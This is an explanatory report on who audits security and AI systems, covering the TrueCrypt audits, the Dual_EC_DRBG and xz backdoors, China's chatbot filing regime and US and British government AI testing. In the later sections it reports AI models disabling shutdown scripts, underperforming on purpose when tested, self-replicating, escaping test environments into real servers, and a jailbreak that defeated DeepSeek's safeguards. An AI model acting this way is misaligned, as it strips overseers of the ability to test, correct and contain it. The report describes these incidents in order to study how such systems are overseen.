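BSI classified the documents as "for official use only", Germany's lowest secrecy marking, and did not publish them for nine years. Böck reported that BSI later said it had tried to give the results to the TrueCrypt Foundation, but that the foundation was not interested. This is hard to check because TrueCrypt's developers were anonymous, and it would explain the delay only until May 2014, when they abandoned the project. Other programmers then took over the code, but Mounir Idrassi, who develops VeraCrypt, the most popular successor, told Böck that BSI had never contacted him.

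On 30 August 2019, a user of FragDenStaat, a website for freedom of information requests, asked BSI for its investigations of TrueCrypt and asked whether the program had contained a back door. On 4 October BSI (2019) sent five documents, replied that it had no findings about a back door, and said that the recipient could not publish any part of the documents. Böck noticed that the first work package was missing and that one document mentioned a seventh. On 13 December Stefan Wehrmeyer, another user of the website, asked for all seven by number. BSI (2019) sent them three days later, in a letter that did not repeat the ban. By the next morning, staff at a university in Aachen were sharing a news headline that accused BSI of concealing TrueCrypt's security problems (Kohler, 2019, *BSI verschweigt Truecrypt-Sicherheitsprobleme*).

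Böck checked the findings against VeraCrypt's code and found that many of the memory problems were still there. He also found that the program could write a 33rd entry to a list with room for 32, a small error of a type that attackers sometimes exploit.

Some people suspected BSI of keeping the flaws for the police and the domestic intelligence service, which answer to the same ministry. Böck thought this unlikely and blamed a habit of secrecy. The findings support him, because most of these flaws would help only someone who already had access to a running computer. But because of the secrecy, people who used the free program did not learn what the state-funded audit had found, while Sirrix, one of the two auditing companies, built a commercial product on TrueCrypt's code.

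### The crowdfunded audit

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents about its surveillance, and many people wondered which encryption they could trust. Matthew Green, a cryptographer, and Kenneth White, a security researcher, asked the public to pay for an audit of the encryption software TrueCrypt. One appeal, White's *The TrueCrypt Audit*, had a goal of $25,000 and raised $46,420. By December they had $62,104 and 32.6 bitcoins from 1,434 donors in more than 90 countries, according to *an update on truecrypt* (2013), a post on Green's blog, Cryptography Engineering. They set up a non-profit, the Open Crypto Audit Project, to spend the money.

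The outsiders also had some help from a state. The Open Technology Fund, which the US government paid for, gave them a substantial amount of auditors' time. Several readers of Green's blog objected to this help and to the choice of American auditors.

Two engineers at the security company iSEC Partners carried out the first phase, examining the code that starts an encrypted computer and the Windows driver, the part of TrueCrypt that runs with the system's highest privileges. Junestam and Guigo (2014), in *Open Crypto Audit Project TrueCrypt Security Assessment*, reported 11 issues, none of high severity, and no sign of a back door. One of the more serious issues was that TrueCrypt turned a password into a key by repeating a calculation only 1,000 or 2,000 times, too few to stop an attacker with a fast computer from guessing passwords quickly. The engineers also found the code hard to read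 and maintain. The project published the report on 14 April 2014, according to NCC Group's *isec completes truecrypt audit*.

Six weeks later, TrueCrypt's website announced that the program was "not secure as it may contain unfixed security issues". The developers never said which issues they meant. Green and White had planned for volunteers to check the cryptography, but now had to decide whether an abandoned program was worth the money. They eventually hired a team at NCC Group and agreed to a flexible start date to keep the price down, as Green told impatient donors in *Another update on the Truecrypt audit* (Cryptography Engineering, 2015). Donations had by then passed $70,000.

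Balducci, Devlin and Ritter (2015), in *Open Crypto Audit Project TrueCrypt Cryptographic Review*, reported four issues and rated two of them high severity. One was the timing weakness that BSI's auditors had described in 2010. The other concerned the random numbers TrueCrypt used to make its keys. The program took some of them from Windows, but if Windows failed to supply any, it continued without warning and used weaker sources. In Cryptography Engineering's *truecrypt report* (2015), Green wrote that he thought this failure was extremely unlikely and that the other sources, such as mouse movements, were probably good enough. The severity rating reflected the possible harm more than its likelihood.

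The two audits covered different ground:

| Subject | BSI's auditors, 2010 | Crowdfunded audit, 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| AES, the main cipher | Yes, line by line | Yes |
| Machine code made from the AES source | Yes | No |
| Less common ciphers, such as Serpent and Twofish | No | No |
| Linux version | Yes | No |
| Keys left in memory | Yes, function by function | A few cases only |
| Date of publication | December 2019 | April 2014 and April 2015 |

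The row on memory shows what was lost because BSI kept its findings secret. Balducci and colleagues wrote that they had not tried to list the places where TrueCrypt failed to erase memory properly, because time was short and attacks that exploit leftover data are hard to prevent anyway. By then, BSI had held such a list for more than four years. Neither group examined the less common ciphers, probably because most users never chose them.

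### The flaws that Forshaw found

On 22 September 2015, the VeraCrypt Team requested identification numbers for two flaws in TrueCrypt and VeraCrypt on Windows (*CVE Request*, 2015). James Forshaw of Google's Project Zero had reported both. The worse flaw let an ordinary program replace the computer's main drive letter, so that Windows itself would load files the attacker had chosen, and the attacker could then take over the whole machine. The *CVE-2015-7358* entry in the database of INCIBE, a Spanish government agency, rates this flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10.

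Both flaws were in the Windows driver, which the first phase of the crowdfunded audit had covered. The scope of that phase explicitly included ways for a user to gain higher privileges. Forshaw (2015) wrote that an audit never guarantees to catch everything, and that the main flaw did not directly expose data on an encrypted drive at rest. Two people had done the audit on a fixed budget, so missing the main flaw was hardly negligent. But donors who had read that the driver had no high-severity issues could easily have felt safer than they were.

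VeraCrypt fixed the flaws within days. A complaint in Project Zero's *Truecrypt 7 Derived Code/Windows* shows that another successor, CipherShed, had to learn of one of them from third parties. Coordinated disclosure is difficult when several groups maintain copies of the same code and the finder does not know about every group.

BSI had meanwhile commissioned a new analysis from the Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology. The work took about six months and considered earlier studies, according to Paderborn University's *Releasing our in-depth Security Analysis of TrueCrypt* (2015). BSI published this one, on 19 November 2015. TrueCrypt protected a stolen laptop well if it was switched off, but "during operation, it is not really able to protect data", the institute's director said in Fraunhofer SIT's *TrueCrypt is safer than expected*. BSI's *Security Analysis of TrueCrypt*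 (2015) thanks Junestam and Guigo for explaining their findings. The outsiders' work was public, so the state's auditors could build on it, but the outsiders had no way to build on the state's 2010 work. BSI later paid for a study of VeraCrypt, and this time the lead developer saw the results before publication, according to the German science news service idw.

### Why a state may keep a flaw to itself

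BSI's main task is defence. Many governments also break into computers to spy or investigate crimes, and a flaw is useful for that only until somebody fixes it. The NSA both spies on foreign systems and helps protect American ones. It kept a flaw in Windows secret, reportedly for more than five years, and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained the tool and published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a fix the month before, but many computers still lacked it in May, when the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to infect more than 200,000 machines. The attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 National Health Service trusts.

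The case for keeping a flaw secret depends largely on whether anyone else will find it. If nobody does, a spy agency gains information and the public loses little. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private stock of about 200 unpublished flaws and estimated in 2017 that outsiders rediscovered about 6 per cent of them within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied flaws in browsers and phones the same year and estimated the rate at 15 to 20 per cent. The two groups used very different samples, so the true rate probably varies widely between kinds of software.

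In the United States, officials from several agencies meet to decide which flaws to disclose. The government reported that it disclosed 39 in the 2023 fiscal year but not how many it kept secret, so outsiders cannot tell which outcome is more common. Chinese rules in force since September 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, often before a fix exists. Some secrecy has little to do with espionage, as when BSI kept its analysis private and the US AI testing centre stopped publishing its research.

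### Dual_EC_DRBG

A state can also put a weakness into a security standard itself. Encryption needs random numbers that nobody can guess, and in 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) approved four methods of generating them. One was Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. It used two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. The generator kept a secret number *s*, and at each step it did two things:

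output = x(*sQ*), without its first 16 bits

next *s* = x(*sP*)

Here *sQ* is the point you get by adding *s* copies of *Q* by the curve's rules, and x() takes that point's horizontal coordinate. No known computer can work back from *sQ* to *s*.

In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two cryptographers at Microsoft, pointed out that somebody could choose the points in this design so that *P* = *dQ* for a number *d* that only they knew. That person could then take one output and recover the point *sQ* by trying all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits. Multiplying *sQ* by *d* gives *dsQ*, which equals *sP* and so reveals the next secret number. From then on, they could predict everything the generator produced. In a test with points they had chosen themselves, Shumow and Ferguson needed only about 32 bytes of output.

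They were careful not to accuse anyone. They could show that a back door was possible, but not that anyone held *d*. No outsider could check how *P* and *Q* had been chosen, and NIST kept the method in its standard for another six years. A NIST scientist had asked about *Q* in 2004. A colleague working on the standard answered that the NSA had rejected choosing *Q* in a verifiable way and that he was not allowed to discuss this publicly. NIST therefore had reason for suspicion before outsiders did, but published the standard anyway.

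In September 2013 *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica reported, citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. The *Times* identified the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG as an apparent example. Within days NIST advised people to stop using it, and it dropped the generator from the draft of a revised standard in April 2014. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default in one of RSA's products. The deal mattered because the generator was slow, and few programmers would have chosen it otherwise. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

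NIST asked outside experts to review how it made cryptographic standards. In July 2014 the experts concluded that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA and had too few cryptographers of its own to question the NSA's advice. They accepted that NIST should keep consulting the NSA, as US law required, but wanted it to be able to reject the advice. Although NIST is a civilian agency with no spying role, its dependence on the NSA for expertise made it a poor check on the NSA.

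Others could also use the weakness. Juniper Networks, which makes firewalls, had built Dual_EC_DRBG into its software with its own *Q*. In December 2015 it announced finding unauthorised code in that software. Researchers led by Stephen Checkoway showed that an intruder had replaced Juniper's *Q* in 2012, which would let anyone who knew the matching *d* read encrypted traffic.

### Heartbleed and the money

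Outsiders are often short of time and money. OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. In April 2014, a researcher at Google and engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon independently reported a flaw in it that became known as Heartbleed. An attacker could send a short message, claim that it was much longer, and get back up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory, which sometimes included passwords and keys. The flaw had been in released versions for two years.

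About half a million trusted websites were vulnerable to Heartbleed, a bug in OpenSSL. OpenSSL's maintainers had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, and only one of them worked on it full time. Large technology companies quickly pledged several million dollars for essential open-source projects, and some of it paid the Open Crypto Audit Project to arrange an audit of OpenSSL. But donors gave first to projects whose flaws had just alarmed them or that they already knew were important.

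### xz: one maintainer and a patient attacker

xz Utils is a set of tools for compressing files that comes with nearly every version of Linux. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, maintained it alone and unpaid. In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him small, useful improvements. The following spring other accounts, which had no history elsewhere, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and should hand over to somebody else. Collin replied in June 2022 that long-term mental health problems had limited how much he could do, and reminded them that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". He mentioned that Jia Tan might soon have a bigger role.

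By early 2023 Jia Tan could change the code directly and publish new versions. That July, Jia Tan asked Google to turn off a feature of xz in the automatic error tests it runs for free on open-source projects. The back door later relied on that feature. In February 2024 Jia Tan released version 5.6.0, which contained the back door.

The harmful code was in compressed files that looked like damaged test samples. The short script that extracted it was only in the packages that Linux distributors downloaded, not in the public record of changes, where a reviewer would normally look. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins also loads xz. In that program, the harmful code ran any command sent in a message signed with the attacker's private key.

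Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, was measuring the speed of a test computer when he noticed that failed logins were using a surprising amount of processing power. A login that should have taken about 0.3 seconds took 0.8. He also remembered an odd error message from a few weeks earlier, and he traced both problems to xz. He told the security team of Debian, a large Linux distribution, and then a private mailing list of distributors, before publishing his findings on 29 March 2024. The back door had reached test versions of several Linux systems but almost none of the stable versions that companies run.

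Open code clearly helped, since Freund could trace the problem into a program he had nothing to do with. But nobody whose job was to check xz had found the back door. If the attacker had written slightly faster code, it would probably have spread to servers around the world within months. A conventional audit might not have helped much, because an auditor who examined xz in 2023 would have found no back door. The weak point was the process that let a stranger become a trusted maintainer, which an audit of a finished program does not cover.

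No government has said that it noticed anything before Freund did. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) learned of the back door from a Linux distributor and, the same day, told users to go back to an older version. Many security researchers suspect that a state was behind Jia Tan, because of the patience and skill involved, but nobody has proved it.

### The list of known flaws

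Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list has given each publicly known flaw a number, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. The more serious flaw Forshaw found in TrueCrypt, for example, is CVE-2015-7358. The non-profit MITRE runs the list under a contract with the US government, but companies and open-source projects around the world assign many of the numbers.

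On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE list's board that its contract to run the list would expire the next day. CISA, which funds the list, extended the contract by eleven months at the last moment. Some board members announced a new CVE Foundation, a non-profit that would seek funding from several sources, and the European Union opened its own database of flaws in May. The extension ended in March 2026 without a second crisis, but the list still depends mainly on American public money. Outsiders find most of the flaws on the list, so one government's budget decision could have disrupted their work everywhere.

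The government also struggles with the volume of entries. The list gained more than 48,000 in 2025. NIST runs a separate database that adds severity ratings and lists of affected products to the entries. That database has had a large backlog since early 2024. In April 2026, NIST announced that it would focus on the most important flaws, such as those attackers were already using, and would not analyze many of the others.

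### What AI has changed for volunteers

In 2025 AI mostly made work harder for the volunteers who receive security reports. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data transfer tool built into billions of devices, and the project had paid rewards for reported flaws since 2019. People began sending long, confident reports, written by chatbots, of flaws that did not exist. A volunteer might need hours to refute a report that somebody had produced in a minute. Stenberg wrote that fewer than one in twenty reports in 2025 described a real vulnerability, and curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026.

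These reports were false alarms, but they could also cause misses, since a tired maintainer may only skim a report of a real flaw. Nick Wellnhofer, the unpaid maintainer of the widely used library libxml2, was spending several hours a week on security reports. In June 2025 he announced that he would no longer keep them secret while he worked on a fix, and would treat them like any other bug report. He later stepped down.

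The reports then became much better. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find a long list of possible problems in curl, and Stenberg's team made about 50 fixes as a result. In January 2026 OpenSSL fixed 12 vulnerabilities, all of which the security company AISLE had found with AI. That March, the Linux developer Willy Tarreau wrote that the kernel's security team was getting five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier. Most of the new reports were correct, so the team could not dismiss them.

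In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. It gave companies and open-source organisations early access so they could repair their software before attackers had similar tools, and it donated $4 million to open-source security groups. At the time of the announcement, maintainers had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws. AI companies now know of large numbers of unpublished flaws, as spy agencies do, but they aim to have them repaired.

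The effort needed to find flaws has fallen faster than the effort needed to fix them. In late 2025, volunteers at FFmpeg, a video tool, complained that Google had used AI to report a flaw in code for a 1995 computer game without offering a repair. Google has since offered more help, and its AI system CodeMender had already contributed 72 security repairs to open-source projects by October 2025. Human maintainers still have to decide whether to accept each repair, and after the xz attack they have more reason to be careful about code from strangers.

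AI also weakens the argument for state secrecy. The estimates of how often outsiders rediscover a flaw date from 2017, when people did nearly all the searching. If several AI systems can now search the same code and find the same old flaws, a government that keeps a flaw to itself can expect its rivals to find it fairly soon.

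## China: AI models approved by the state alone

China is the closest existing example of AI oversight by the state alone. A company must file a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, before offering it to the public in China. Officials can keep the service offline until they are satisfied with its answers.

China is not a pure example of oversight by government alone, because companies test their own models before officials do, and state-backed laboratories and universities publish evaluations. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, also compares the risks of Chinese and foreign models. But only the state can insist on testing a service before release or hold it back.

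### From application to approval

The duty to file comes from Article 17 of China's 2023 rules on generative AI. It covers services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice means almost any chatbot or image generator open to the public. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, reconstructed the procedure from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024:

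1. The company files its algorithm with the central CAC. This is largely a formality.
2. It tests the model against a national technical standard and writes a self-assessment report.
3. It sends the report to the CAC's provincial office with four other documents: the user agreement, the rules for the people who label its training data, a list of blocked keywords, and a set of test questions.
4. It gives the office test accounts, so that officials can try the model before release. Some lawyers said that the CAC hires outside agencies for this work, but Bit Wise could not find out which ones.
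5. If the officials object to the model's behaviour, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. This can take several rounds.
6. The CAC adds the service to a public list, and the company has to display the model's name and filing number in its product.

Bit Wise's sources contradicted one another on some points, such as whether provincial offices test models themselves or only forward the paperwork to Beijing. But the basic structure has lasted. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide by Chinese lawyers (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), describes the same two filings, one with the central CAC and one with its provincial office.

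Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang described it as registration, while Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, thought regulators treated it more like licensing, withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. The interviews support Sheehan's view. One lawyer explained that a company cannot formally fail because it can always change the model and try again, but some may be stuck doing this for a long time.

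The CAC had accepted 190 generative AI services by August 2024 and 346 by the following March, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The total reached 1,245 by the end of October 2026, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). Another 955 applications, which only use a model that has already been filed, had gone through a simpler local registration. In September and October 2026, the CAC accepted 133 services, more than two a day. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the agency was already struggling with the volume and was considering limiting thorough reviews to high-risk models.

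### What the standard requires

Companies test their models against *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025) issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The standard is recommended rather than compulsory, as the prefix "GB/T" indicates, but one of its stated purposes is to support filing, so a company that ignored it would probably struggle to get approval.

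| Item | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| General question bank | 2,000 questions | 90 per cent of answers free of all 31 listed risks, in samples of 1,000 |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Refuses at least 95 per cent of a sample of 300 |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Refuses no more than 5 per cent of a sample of 300 |
| Blocked keywords | 10,000, updated weekly | None |
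| Each source of training data | None | No more than 5 per cent illegal or "unhealthy" content |

Testers have to check the general questions once by hand and once with software. The company writes the questions itself and has to update them every month.

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", including calls to overthrow the socialist system, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial violations such as copying protected work, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. The remaining two are inaccurate answers and useless answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

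A company needs at least 50 questions on each of the first 17 risks, but only 20 on each of the other 14. That makes at least 850 questions on political, social and discrimination risks, and at least 280 on everything else. The company may divide the remaining 870 as it likes.

The pass mark applies to all the questions together, so a model could answer every question on one risk badly and still pass if it did well on the rest. A risk with 50 questions makes up only 2.5 per cent of a 2,000-question bank. A 90 per cent pass mark also suits some harms better than others, because a chatbot that gives usable instructions for making a nerve agent in one answer out of ten is much more dangerous than one that produces insults at the same rate.

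The questions that a model should answer include ones about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A company therefore cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics at all, and the chatbot has to discuss these subjects in a way that officials accept.

### What the tests leave out

None of the 31 risks specifically concerns building weapons, hacking, deceiving testers or escaping human control. An examiner could still count instructions for a bomb as a threat to national security or as content that another law prohibits. But the tests cover answers to questions, so they do not measure whether a model can carry out a multi-step cyberattack or whether it behaves differently when it recognises a test.

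The standard grew out of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024) by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which works under the CAC. In that document, TC260 told companies in general terms to watch for long-term risks, but the 2025 list of risks contains nothing comparable.

The drafters of the filing standard had relevant expertise. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that AI agents built on a Meta model could make working copies of themselves in 50 per cent of trials, and agents built on an Alibaba model in 90 per cent. The researchers had instructed the agents to do so, which makes the result less alarming, but they were testing a capability that the filing standard does not cover. Fudan helped to draft the standard, and two of the researchers, Pan Xudong and Yang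 Min, are among the named drafters.

DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei also helped write the tests that they now give themselves. Their engineers knew the technology, but they also had reason to prefer tests that their products could pass. That preference may not explain the gap, because the state had its own priorities. All the insiders Bit Wise interviewed expected officials to focus on content. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, likewise described control of politically sensitive content as the main reason for China's binding AI rules up to that point.

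Other Chinese institutions have tested for risks the standard omits. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangers including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, deception, and self-replication. It found that no model had crossed its "red lines", but it could not rule out that most models needed extra precautions against biological and chemical misuse. Companies do not need to pass these tests to get a filing number. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China still lagged behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

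### The shift towards loss of control

China's advice to developers has changed faster than its tests. TC260 issued its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), that version already raised the possibility that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second version, issued a year later, added a principle of "preventing loss of control" and warned that terrorists might obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons from AI. It advised developers to keep such material out of training data and proposed "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer noted that the document was not binding.

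TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, treats some of these dangers as no longer hypothetical. It cites reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, performed worse on purpose when they detected a test, and broke out of a test environment into real systems. It attributes these cases to industry reports, not to tests by Chinese regulators. The preface also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and that people may be unable to predict or control where this leads. The framework still calls innovation the first priority.

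Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that week that China urgently needed regular, specialised tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components, and the strength of models' safeguards, according to China National Radio's *What AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 Focuses On* (2026). The 2025 standard already requires companies to check their models for back doors, so at least part of the problem is probably enforcement. The standard's English translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also had doubts about how enforceable its stricter requirements were, given the fierce competition among Chinese developers.

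Meanwhile, Chinese leaders and regulators used stronger language about controlling AI. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents that named "operational loss of control" as a risk and told developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. In July President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

China still has no single national law on AI. On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that China would speed up work on a comprehensive one and set safety standards for AI's whole life cycle, according to Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026).

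Life-cycle standards could matter a lot, because under the filing system regulators examine a service only when a company is about to offer it to the public. In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased, escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. A Chinese company could have a similar accident before it had any reason to file. *Who Is to Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?* (Zhong Yan, 2026), a commentary on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, presented the incident as evidence that the United States paid too little attention to safety. Chinese warnings about loss of control are therefore partly criticism of a rival, though they may also be sincere.

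The journal itself went further on 16 November, when it published *How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*. In that essay, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs also notes that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view, and that the essay does not call for slowing down. The warning is one sentence in a long essay on international cooperation, much of which concerns export controls and the gap between rich and poor countries. Its publication is good evidence that the subject has become respectable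 in the Party, but does little to show that officials have begun testing for these risks.

### What outsiders can learn

The CAC's notices list the services it has accepted, but not their scores, the changes it demanded or the services it has not accepted. It has not revealed what its inspectors test. They may examine dangerous capabilities in secret, or another part of the state may do so. Outsiders cannot tell whether the CAC has tested for these capabilities or, if it has, whether it found any.

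Users may report an unlawful service to the authorities, but a researcher who cannot see the company's report or the inspectors' findings can dispute few specifics. Publicly criticising the political questions would also be risky for anyone in China.

However, many Chinese developers let anyone download their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Outsiders can therefore often test a Chinese model more thoroughly than a closed American one. DeepSeek had completed its filing by March 2025, but that September the US government's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. The American models in the comparison complied with 8 per cent.

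The US government wants American companies to beat foreign competitors, so its choice of tests deserves some suspicion, but researchers elsewhere can download the weights and repeat the tests. The result does not show that DeepSeek cheated in its filing, because the Chinese standard's numerical pass marks do not specifically cover jailbreaks. Companies are only told to monitor for malicious inputs.

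In July 2026, American and British government testers jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The Straits Times reported that in August the model, despite its low hacking score, got around the restrictions of a British test environment. The CAC's notices contain no comparable information about any model.

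In the new framework, TC260 criticises closed models because outsiders can hardly audit their safeguards. Outsiders can hardly audit the CAC's tests either. The committee also warns that users can remove the safeguards from open models, and that the developer cannot then repair every copy. Approving a chatbot in China does little to control what people do with its weights elsewhere.

### The case for the system

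The CAC can require access to a model before release, demand changes and test again, much as Frances Kelsey kept returning the thalidomide application because the company's evidence of safety was inadequate. An evaluator with a voluntary agreement cannot force changes and depends on the company's willingness to listen. The CAC also appears to stay in touch with companies after release, so it can intervene without waiting for a new model.

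Despite the requirement, Chinese companies have released more than a thousand services, including some of the world's best open models. The limit on unnecessary refusals also addresses a common complaint that regulators care only about preventing harm and ignore the downsides of caution. Some of the system's checks, such as those for privacy and child protection, matter to people whether or not they share the Party's politics.

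China's approval process mainly covers services for the public in China, so a company can launch abroad or sell to businesses while it waits for approval. The process does not cover most of what happens inside a laboratory before release. According to The Straits Times, China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, although developers may commission outside assessments.

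The strongest argument for the system may be that the government could extend it easily. Four months after the first framework appeared, TC260 published a draft plan for the standards needed to carry it out. Within another nine months, some of those standards, which cover the labelling of AI-generated content, were in force. The CAC already has the filing offices, the test accounts and the power to withhold approval. It could add tests for weapons knowledge or deception without waiting for the new AI law, though it would need more specialists to run them.

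## Government AI testers in the United States and Britain, and a breach Australia learned of late

Government testers in the United States and Britain look for dangers that China's filing standard leaves out, such as help with cyberattacks. Unlike China's regulator, however, they need a company's consent to test its unreleased models. Both countries announced testing institutes in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England. The two institutes began with similar aims and tested some models together. Three years later, the British institute still publishes detailed results, but the American one has largely stopped.

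### The American centre under three names

The US AI Safety Institute began as part of NIST, the standards agency that had approved Dual_EC_DRBG on the NSA's advice. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. Late that year the institute and its British counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their findings. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public transparency or include every frontier developer. The institute published voluntarily, so a later administration could stop without breaking any promise to the public.

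In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre was to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to assess foreign models. By late October 2026 it had become CAISSI, probably because of a presidential order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) describes the order.

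The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press story carried by ABC News. In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since then.

### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the text of which is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up a new way for the government to examine frontier models, in which the NSA has the most important role:

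1. Several agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still working on qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
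5. The developer and the government may choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can repair their systems early.

A developer can decline to take part at any stage, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. The order does not mention CAISI, and the agencies running the process only have to consult its parent, NIST. CAISI therefore gained no power to demand a model or delay a release, and a spy agency took the lead in the government's new work on AI and hacking.

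The Congressional Research Service warned that the scheme could leave gaps if major developers stayed out, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. The classified tests also cover only hacking, so being unusually good at helping someone make a pathogen, or at deceiving its developer, would not make a model qualify.

The government has relied on compulsion as well as companies' goodwill. The Congressional Research Service reported that by early July the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, though nothing in the order provides for this. A government without a licensing law may still be able to stop a company, but unless it publishes its criteria, developers cannot predict when it will act and outsiders cannot judge whether it had good reasons.

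Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The NSA, which decides which models count as especially capable of hacking, is therefore also a likely customer for them. Its double role in computer security led it to keep secret the Windows flaw that EternalBlue exploited, and is a reason for someone else to check its conclusions.

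### Silence and the White House

By August 2026 members of Congress were asking why CAISI had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed. Its best-known evaluations since its 2025 name change, of DeepSeek and Kimi K3, were both of Chinese models. This pattern is consistent with a government promoting its own companies, but there is also a more innocent explanation. The centre could download the Chinese models without anyone's permission, but if it published a harsh report on an American model, it could lose early access to the next one.

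Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through a private partner. On 28 October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions it had developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The questions concern procedures that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on them. A typical model answered about half correctly, and the best about 67 per cent. Models often identified a possible harmful use for a question and answered it anyway.

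The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale published the results. This is better than leaving them unpublished, but Scale is an awkward substitute for a public agency because it sells testing services to the companies and governments that use AI, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 per cent of it in 2025.

According to a November Associated Press story, officials had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect people still working there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics feared that political staff might alter or tone down findings to please the industry, but nobody has shown this has happened. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

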